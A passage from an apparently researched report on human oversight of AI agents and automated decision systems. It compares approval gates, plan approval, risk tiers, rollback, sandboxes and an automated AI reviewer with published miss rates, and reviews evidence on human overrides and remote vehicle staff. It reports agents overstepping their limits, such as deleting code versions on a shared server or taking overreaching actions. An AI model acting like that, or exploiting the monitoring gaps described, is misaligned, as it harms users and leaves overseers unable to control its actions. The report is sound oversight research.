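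No human supervisor took part in the benchmark, so it can't show whether people would act on what a model pointed out. Its real sessions contain only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. The researchers added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex in five research tasks, and in one it disclosed that test material had leaked into the training data and inflated a score. These examples are encouraging, but five chosen cases can't establish a success rate. A monitor that misses four in ten important decisions could also do harm if the supervisor assumes that anything it doesn't flag is safe.

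### Approving the plan

A company can also change what the person approves, or when. With plan approval, the agent drafts a list of steps, the supervisor edits or rejects them, and the agent carries out the approved version. The manufacturer's agent might propose to pay Friday's 90 invoices from a particular account and hold back two that lack delivery notes. One decision by the clerk would replace 90 prompts, and she could stop a bad plan before the agent had done anything.

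However, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. For example, a person could reasonably approve a plan to pay Friday's invoices without knowing that one of them has a forger's account number. Early experiments suggest that plan approval does more to keep people from encountering problematic actions than to help them correct those that occur. It would therefore complement a check on individual payments but could not replace it.

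### Asking only about risky or irreversible actions

Escalation by risk reserves approval prompts for actions that could do serious or permanent harm. Someone first sorts the possible actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The agent then takes and logs the harmless actions, asks before taking consequential ones, and refuses the most dangerous. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's agent Operator worked roughly like this. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch actively on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

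This arrangement depends on accurate sorting. Yan also built a program in which an AI model sorted software tools into categories such as deleting or spending, then simulated a ban on each category. The program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending its least confident decisions to a person cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. Most of the remaining misses were mistakes made with high confidence, so nobody would be prompted to check them.

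The checkpoint must also come before the damage and be enforced. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if she arrives after the consequential change. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that the software around an agent enforces some checkpoints, while others depend on the agent following an instruction to stop. If the manufacturer only tells its agent to wait for the controller's approval, the agent may misread the instruction and pay. The bank's system can prevent this by requiring the controller's signature.

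Even a reliable approval gate needs someone to judge which requests to approve. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a control system blocked 100 per cent of high-risk requests that lacked approval. But the researchers generated the approvals at random, and they say the test concerns the gate and not human judgment.

### Undoing the action, or containing it

Rollback lets the agent act before the supervisor reviews its work. The system saves a copy of the files or settings, the agent makes its changes, and the supervisor restores the copy if she finds a problem. She can take her time as long as nothing irreversible happens before she finishes. Programmers already work this way with version control, which stores earlier versions of their code.

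*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible when an agent takes consequential and irreversible actions. The manufacturer can restore a supplier's old address in its register, but it can't recover money that a forger has withdrawn. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible versions of an action when available, such as drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin instead of permanent deletion. Holding payments in the clerk's queue for an hour likewise keeps them as drafts, but she still has to find the bad ones before the hour is up.

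A sandbox limits the damage without relying on anyone's attention, because the agent can read, write and run programs only within a closed environment. The manufacturer could let its agent match copies of the month's invoices with no connection to the bank, and an employee would then send the payments, but the agent would no longer do the most useful part of the job. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

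### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code users who want fewer prompts without giving up all protection. It hands approvals to another AI model. When the agent proposes an action, the system goes through these steps:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files within the project, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
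2. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the reviewer considers the same action again, this time reasoning at length before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the refusal goes back to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer way. The system turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When the agent runs without a user interface, the system ends the session instead.

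The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The reviewer is meant to stop cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting versions of the code on a shared server.

Anthropic published these error rates, measured when the reviewer ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

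| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 actions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

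Anthropic calls the 17 per cent figure "the honest number", and it is the most relevant one because those agents really tried to do something dangerous. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Yan cites an outside stress test, AmPermBench, which found that automated permission systems failed to escalate some actions that needed it when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

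Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permissions, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves every action. That is reasonable, but the company did not show the 52 actions to human supervisors, so nobody knows how many a careful person would have stopped. The 40 per cent of overreach that people allowed in the simulated day cannot be used as an estimate, because it comes from different actions and a different definition of failure.

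Under auto mode, the user no longer judges most risky actions one at a time, but she still chooses whether to use the mode, which outside services to trust and which kinds of action to always block. Her instructions matter more than before because the reviewer searches them for consent. She also has to review the edits that never reached the reviewer and decide what to do when repeated refusals stop the session. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

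In the simulated day, letting people overrule the automated reviewer kept the assistant useful but weakened the protection against overreach. The reviewer objected to all seven overreaching actions and to three of the 11 necessary ones, including the airport ride. If its objections had been final, it would have blocked all ten. With people making the final decision, 97 per cent of the necessary actions went ahead, but so did 46 per cent of the overreaching ones. The reviewer's perfect record on overreach covers only seven scripted actions, too few to expect the same result elsewhere.

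### Protection, speed and satisfaction

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that tests of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and how well people recover from failures. Few of the arrangements have evidence on more than one or two of these measures. A screen can be faster or better liked without reducing harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Closest evidence on harm prevented | Other evidence |
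|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60% of overreach blocked in a simulation | Most prompts and longest decision time of the three arrangements; high sense of control |
| Advance rules | 40% blocked in the same simulation | Fewer prompts; no reliable saving of time |
| Automated review with referral to a person | 54% blocked in the same simulation | Ten prompts instead of 18 |
| Auto mode | 83% of 52 recorded dangerous actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
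| New review screen | No change in wrong answers caught, in staged tasks | Possibly faster; more confidence in missed errors |
| AI that flags important decisions | Evidence found in up to 61% of real sessions, with no supervisor in the test | Five illustrative cases |
| Plan approval | Early signs that people meet fewer problematic actions | One decision can replace many prompts |
| Escalation tiers, rollback, sandboxes | Mainly arguments from design; one test of sorting errors | Known costs in setup and lost capability |

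A system's design can sometimes show, without an experiment, that a harmful action is impossible. For example, an agent with no connection to the bank cannot send a payment. It is uncertain how often companies will open that connection because it makes the agent more useful. Rollback and escalation depend much more on people and on correct sorting, so the lack of trials that count prevented harm matters more for them.

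For the manufacturer, this evidence favours blocking the most harmful actions over asking the clerk about them more often. The manufacturer could bar payments to any changed bank account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already in the register. The clerk would have fewer prompts to answer, and a forged request would not succeed just because a tired clerk approved it. The rule would also delay payments to honest suppliers who had changed banks, but those payments could still go out the next day.

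## Do human overrides improve decisions in real organizations?

A rule that bars payments to changed bank accounts stops a clerk from deciding whether to make them. This hurts the company only if the clerk's judgment would have been better than following the rule. A person who overrides a system replaces its decision or recommendation with their own, which can correct a mistake or introduce one. The best records of overrides come from software that makes recommendations and leaves the action to a person. These records still matter for agents because courts, public agencies and employers often know the outcome, such as whether a defendant returned to court or how long a new employee stayed.

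Researchers who study real overrides don't know what would have happened without them. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up for trial. Researchers have to infer that missing outcome, so their conclusions depend on how accurate the inference is.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best case for human judgment comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later trouble, such as another call or the child's removal from home. If the score for removal reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's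 approval to turn the case away. It later emerged that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history as though it had none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. It had shown hotline workers false scores about endangered children, which researchers could not ethically have done themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores afterwards, so for each case they had both the score the worker saw and the correct one. If workers had just followed the displayed score, cases with the same displayed score would have gone to investigation equally often, whatever the correct score was.

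Workers followed the tool's scores less often when the scores were wrong. They sent for investigation 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30 per cent of the others.

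These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. A social worker visits each investigated family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The hotline workers had therefore found families who, in a colleague's judgment, needed help, and had not just reproduced a score they couldn't see.

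The workers did take the tool into account. Before its launch, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could correct the tool because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves and had learned to make these decisions without a score. The researchers leave open whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

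This result has limits, because workers still sent most of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation and most of the scoring errors were small. Workers could also have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong, by reading the records and giving the score only some weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that the workers corrected individual cases without realizing that the tool was broken. Of the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, real-time oversight partly worked, but systemic oversight was missing.

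### Judges and a bail algorithm

Evidence from bail judges suggests the opposite. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

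Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Just counting misconduct among the people each judge released would have made strict judges look good because they took fewer risks.

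That group includes people whom the judge jailed, so their conduct is unknown. Angelova and colleagues estimated it by comparing judges. The court assigned cases practically at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100 per cent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if a judge released everyone. They repeated the exercise for defendants below each risk score. For those whom the algorithm would have released, just over 80 per cent of the total, the estimate was 13.8 per cent.

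By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. For a judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, that is about 19 more people who missed court or were arrested again. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less precise, with a standard error of 14 points.

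Angelova and colleagues also calculate that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate, which was 15.9 per cent among released defendants, by releasing everyone. The number of incidents would have risen, however. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have produced about 147 cases, a rate of 14.7 per cent.

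### How good were the good judges?

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues take this to show that a skilled person can still add value, but the study had few judges and the figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or about twice as large. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger, because those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

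To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into high-skill and low-skill groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 85 per cent chance of being worse would qualify. The comparison can show how better judges differ from worse ones, but the high-skill group is broader than the few who probably beat the algorithm.

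The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. The groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used private information, meaning facts the judge had but the algorithm did not. The judges usually decided before the hearing from a written report, which might mention that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness.

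Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions using only the information available to the first. High-skill judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they considered helped. Low-skill judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, and they gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

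Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The results were also similar across groups of defendants. This makes it unlikely that the judges looked unskilled simply because they had different priorities, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates, though it doesn't exclude every other motive.

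### Managers and a hiring test

Employers face a similar problem when a manager rejects a test result. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The study measured success mainly by how long people stayed, because half of the completed jobs lasted 99 days or less and every firm paid for training.

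After employers introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25 per cent longer. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as six exceptions because six greens remain. Hiring five yellows would have produced 50 exceptions, so the exception rate is 12 per cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

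Managers might make many exceptions because they learned something important in interviews, or because they prefer people who share their hobbies. The employees' later record helps to show which. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and found that those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

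Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. This inference is weaker than the one in the bail study because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, although the researchers accounted for differences in the applicants' ratings. They also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired an applicant rated yellow after all the green ones turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. In the firms that recorded output per hour, overruling the test more often was not associated with higher output, which is evidence against the possibility that managers were choosing faster workers who would leave sooner.

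Comparing managers also can't show that every exception did harm. The first few may have been justified and the rest not. If so, a firm would do better to limit exceptions than to ban them.

The table shows how each study fills in the outcome that nobody observed.

| People studied | Substitute for the missing outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers | The correct score, recalculated later | A correct score is still only a prediction about the child |
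| Bail judges | Misconduct among similar defendants whom other judges released | The estimate depends on extending a line to 100 per cent release |
| Hiring managers | The hires of managers at the same location who made fewer exceptions | A declined job offer can look like an exception |

### Can both results be right?

The hotline and bail studies measure different things, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people override wrong scores more often than right ones, whereas Angelova and colleagues asked whether all of a judge's disagreements with the algorithm, taken together, helped. People can override wrong scores more often than right ones and still make decisions worse overall.

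Suppose a tool flags 1,000 cases and is right about 900 of them. Staff override 43 per cent of the wrong flags, as the hotline workers did, and 30 per cent of the right ones. They can evidently tell the two apart to some degree, but because there are so many more right flags, they correct 43 mistakes and create 270. As with the clerk who stops good payments, whether a modest ability to spot errors is enough depends on how often the tool is wrong.

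Not all of the 270 would have been mistakes at the hotline. The score measured long-term risk, but workers also had to consider what the caller had said and whether someone had recently investigated the family. A worker could accept the score and still have good reason not to send an investigator. The bail algorithm predicted almost exactly what the law told judges to consider, so judges had fewer good reasons to disagree with it. An override is more likely to help when the system's target leaves out something the decision should take into account.

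### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Unlike these studies, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the quality of the system. In its experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 résumés to pick out applicants whose mathematical ability exceeded a threshold. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them either no AI or one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey of adults' skills that included a mathematics test.

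He calls the study a field experiment, and the recruiters did a familiar kind of work for their usual hourly pay plus a bonus for accuracy. But the applications were artificial and no applicant could get a job, so under this report's definitions it was a simulation. The table covers the last 32 résumés, which came after a practice period with feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each figure for a group with AI is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated difference between the two groups.

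| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per résumé | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than those with the 75 per cent AI, and followed its advice more often. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a company may get better results by choosing a worse one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with none, so it would be equally fair to say that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder. The difference in time between the two AI groups is clear, but the number of sections they opened in each application did not differ significantly.

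The claim about accuracy is less well supported. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance. The weaker AI's advantage appears mainly on a scale that also gives credit for confidence, where it is borderline statistically significant.

A larger effect appears when the recruiters are compared with their own AI. The better AI was right about 85 per cent of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only about 74 per cent of the time. For every 100 résumés, their overrides introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. With the weaker AI, overrides introduced about as many errors as they corrected. "Falling asleep" therefore describes only part of the problem. Recruiters with the better AI looked less closely at the résumés but kept overriding its advice, and they would have scored higher if they had accepted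 all of it.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

As well as improving accuracy, human oversight is supposed to protect people from discrimination. European law relies on it to do so, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

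The participants were real professionals making staged decisions online. The job on offer was adding up numbers for five minutes, the loan was part of an economic game, and the participants earned a few euros depending on how well their chosen applicant had done. The results are evidence about how professionals respond to advice, and only indirectly about what happens in banks and personnel departments.

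The participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms.

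Yet the advice still changed who was chosen. Participants favoured women over men without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not eliminate bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent with either AI or none. A company could therefore see the low rate of agreement, conclude that its staff were thinking for themselves, and miss that the system was pushing all of them in the same direction.

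The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who get a warning about the system but no instructions on how to respond. It did not test supervisors whose job was to look for discrimination, or who could compare outcomes across many applicants, where a preference for men is much easier to see than in 12 choices.

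### The wider record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

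Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern closely. They were right 72 per cent of the time on their own. They matched an AI of about the same ability when paired with it, but fell well short of a much better one. The typical bail judge also fits, having predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm. The pooled studies are experiments, many with simple tasks and no lasting consequences, so their agreement with court records is stronger evidence than another experiment would be.

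A company can't determine from an average across studies whether its own staff should be free to override a system. The hotline workers had information that the tool lacked or had misread. Experiments that give the person and the AI the same picture or table of facts remove that advantage, which is the best reason for having a person involved.

### Information, feedback and incentives

Useful overrides differ most clearly from harmful ones in whether the person knows something relevant that the system does not. Extra information alone is not enough, since the low-skill judges also had it and it made their decisions worse. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges said they gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. A company that lets people override a system could ask them to record which fact the system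 missed, then check after a few hundred overrides which kinds of facts mattered.

People also need to find out whether their decisions were right, which is difficult in many jobs. A judge who releases someone may later learn of a new arrest, but a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have caused trouble. Seeing only the mistakes of leniency could make anyone more severe over time. Managers likewise don't find out that an applicant they turned down would have done well. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants complained that they had no feedback on their own or the AI's performance, and asked for better guidance on when to override. None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so its benefit here is plausible but unmeasured.

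Incentives clearly change how often people override algorithms, though not necessarily for the better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny had made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

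A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Since the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, one explanation is that they expect less blame for a mistake if they can point to the advice they followed. Under such incentives, a low override rate might show only that staff are protecting themselves.

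### What carries over to agents

The need for independent information is the finding that applies most directly to AI agents. The hotline workers could correct the tool because they could open the family's records themselves. A clerk who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice can't do the same, but if she can open the original and knows the supplier, she may know something the agent doesn't. Her advantage could shrink as companies give agents access to more of their email and files.

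Override rates from settings where a person decides every case don't transfer well to agents that act by default. A judge has to rule on each case, so the record shows every time she disagrees with the algorithm. When an agent makes payments unless a clerk stops them, a completed payment may mean that the clerk examined it and agreed, or that she didn't check it.

The manufacturer could use the bail study's method to test whether its clerks do better than the risk scores alone. Suppose it assigns payments at random to two clerks, and each stops 50 out of 1,000. One catches eight bad payments and the other four. If automatically stopping the 50 payments with the highest risk scores would have caught six, the first clerk did better than that rule and the second did worse. Comparing equal numbers of stops keeps a cautious clerk from looking skilled merely because she stops more payments. A real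 comparison would need far more payments, since Angelova and colleagues generally could not assess individual judges reliably even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

The clerk has an advantage that the judges and recruiters lacked. They had to make a final prediction from the facts in front of them, whereas she can hold a payment, phone the supplier and release the money if all is well. She doesn't have to be right every time she holds a payment, because a needless stop costs €20 and a bad payment costs €8,000. The calls pay for themselves if one in 400 uncovers a forgery.

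## How many systems can one person supervise?

The clerk can make only six ten-minute phone calls in an hour, which limits how many payments she can supervise, however worthwhile the calls are. Companies want to know that limit because an agent saves little if it needs its own full-time supervisor. Supervision has also failed when each system had its own supervisor, even though that arrangement sounds safest.

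### One driver and one car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, a camera facing the driver and her phone records. The table is based on the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

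| Time before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent and leaves emergency braking to the driver | Still looking down |
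| About 1 second | Keeps going | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The system tracked the woman until the crash without ever classifying her as a pedestrian or predicting her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the impact. The company had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

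The Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard. Fatigue, intoxication and inexperience with the system played no part. The Board called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The NTSB also criticized how Uber supervised its drivers. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two. According to the NTSB, this gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber could have checked camera recordings to see whether its drivers were watching the road, but it rarely did. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. A single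 crash can't show how often safety drivers stop watching, but it does show that assigning one person to each car doesn't ensure effective supervision if nobody checks whether that person is paying attention.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate "fan-out". Suppose each system runs unattended for a time NT and then needs an intervention that lasts a time IT. The formula is:

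fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a system runs unattended for 12 minutes and each intervention takes three, one person can attend to four other systems while the first one runs. She can therefore supervise five in total, with no idle time.

In practice she also has to notice that a system needs her and work out what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied the control of several unmanned aircraft at once, extended the formula by adding this waiting time, WT, to the intervention:

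fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With three minutes of waiting, the number of systems one person can supervise falls from five to three (12 / 6 + 1). Better displays can therefore raise the number by shortening the wait, even if the systems are no more reliable. But the formula works only for problems that somebody eventually notices. When the manufacturer's agent pays a forged invoice, nothing stops and no alarm sounds, so the wait may never end.

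### When several systems need help at once

Both formulas use averages, as if the systems took turns to fail. Suppose instead that failures begin at random, that running and intervention times vary randomly around 12 and three minutes, and that the person notices every failure immediately. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

| Systems per person | Failures that begin while she is busy | Average wait before she starts |
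|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 69% | 3.7 minutes |

Failures with a common cause are worse. If a power cut stops all five systems together, the last one waits 12 minutes. Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time.

How much this matters depends on what the system does while it waits. A robot that stops safely loses only time. The clerk can hold ten suspicious payments in a few seconds and phone the suppliers later, but she has to read the payments first. An average of 12 enter her queue each hour, which she can easily handle at a minute each. If 200 arrive together at the end of the quarter, she can read only 60 before the hour runs out, and the other 140 go to the bank unread.

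### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Operators of driverless taxis employ people in remote centres to help when a car's software cannot determine what to do. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person. The ratio on the road is probably lower because some of the fleet will be parked or charging, although some of the 70 people deal with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo treats its exact ratios as confidential.

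One person can serve so many cars because she doesn't watch them. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around. Software passes the question to an available agent with the right certification, who answers it and is then free to take another. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

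The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of what this requires. If an agent took 20 seconds to answer each question, they could keep up with 43 cars only if each car ran for at least 14 minutes between questions. That would leave the agent no breaks, so the cars must run longer between questions or the agents must answer faster. Waymo does not publish the answer time or the interval between questions.

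The ratio describes what Gaube and colleagues call handover, in which the system asks for help. Nobody in the remote centre is watching for mistakes a car makes without asking. Waymo relies on the car to avoid collisions, and says that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, it is a good reason to use few supervisors, but it doesn't show that 70 people could catch the remaining failures.

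### What the companies told the Senate

US Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies on 3 February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. All seven replied: Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026). The table combines their letters with later answers that Markey's office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay | Shift |
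|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, though a tool can prompt a stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph; never used outside training | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
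| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12 hours |

These delays, measured in milliseconds, cover only the signal's travel time, not the time a person needs to understand the scene. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. For supervision, the time from a problem to a correct answer matters more than signal delay. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, so some waits may be long.

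All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the workload or tell whether it is falling. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions changed. Waymo said that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote programme in 2025, including training and daily operations. Such an audit can confirm that procedures exist and that staff follow them, but it doesn't show outsiders how often staff intervene.

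The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. His office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. His office asks whether a slow connection contributed but doesn't establish that it did. The case at least shows that a quick answer can be wrong, so response times alone can't justify a staffing ratio. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate the practice.

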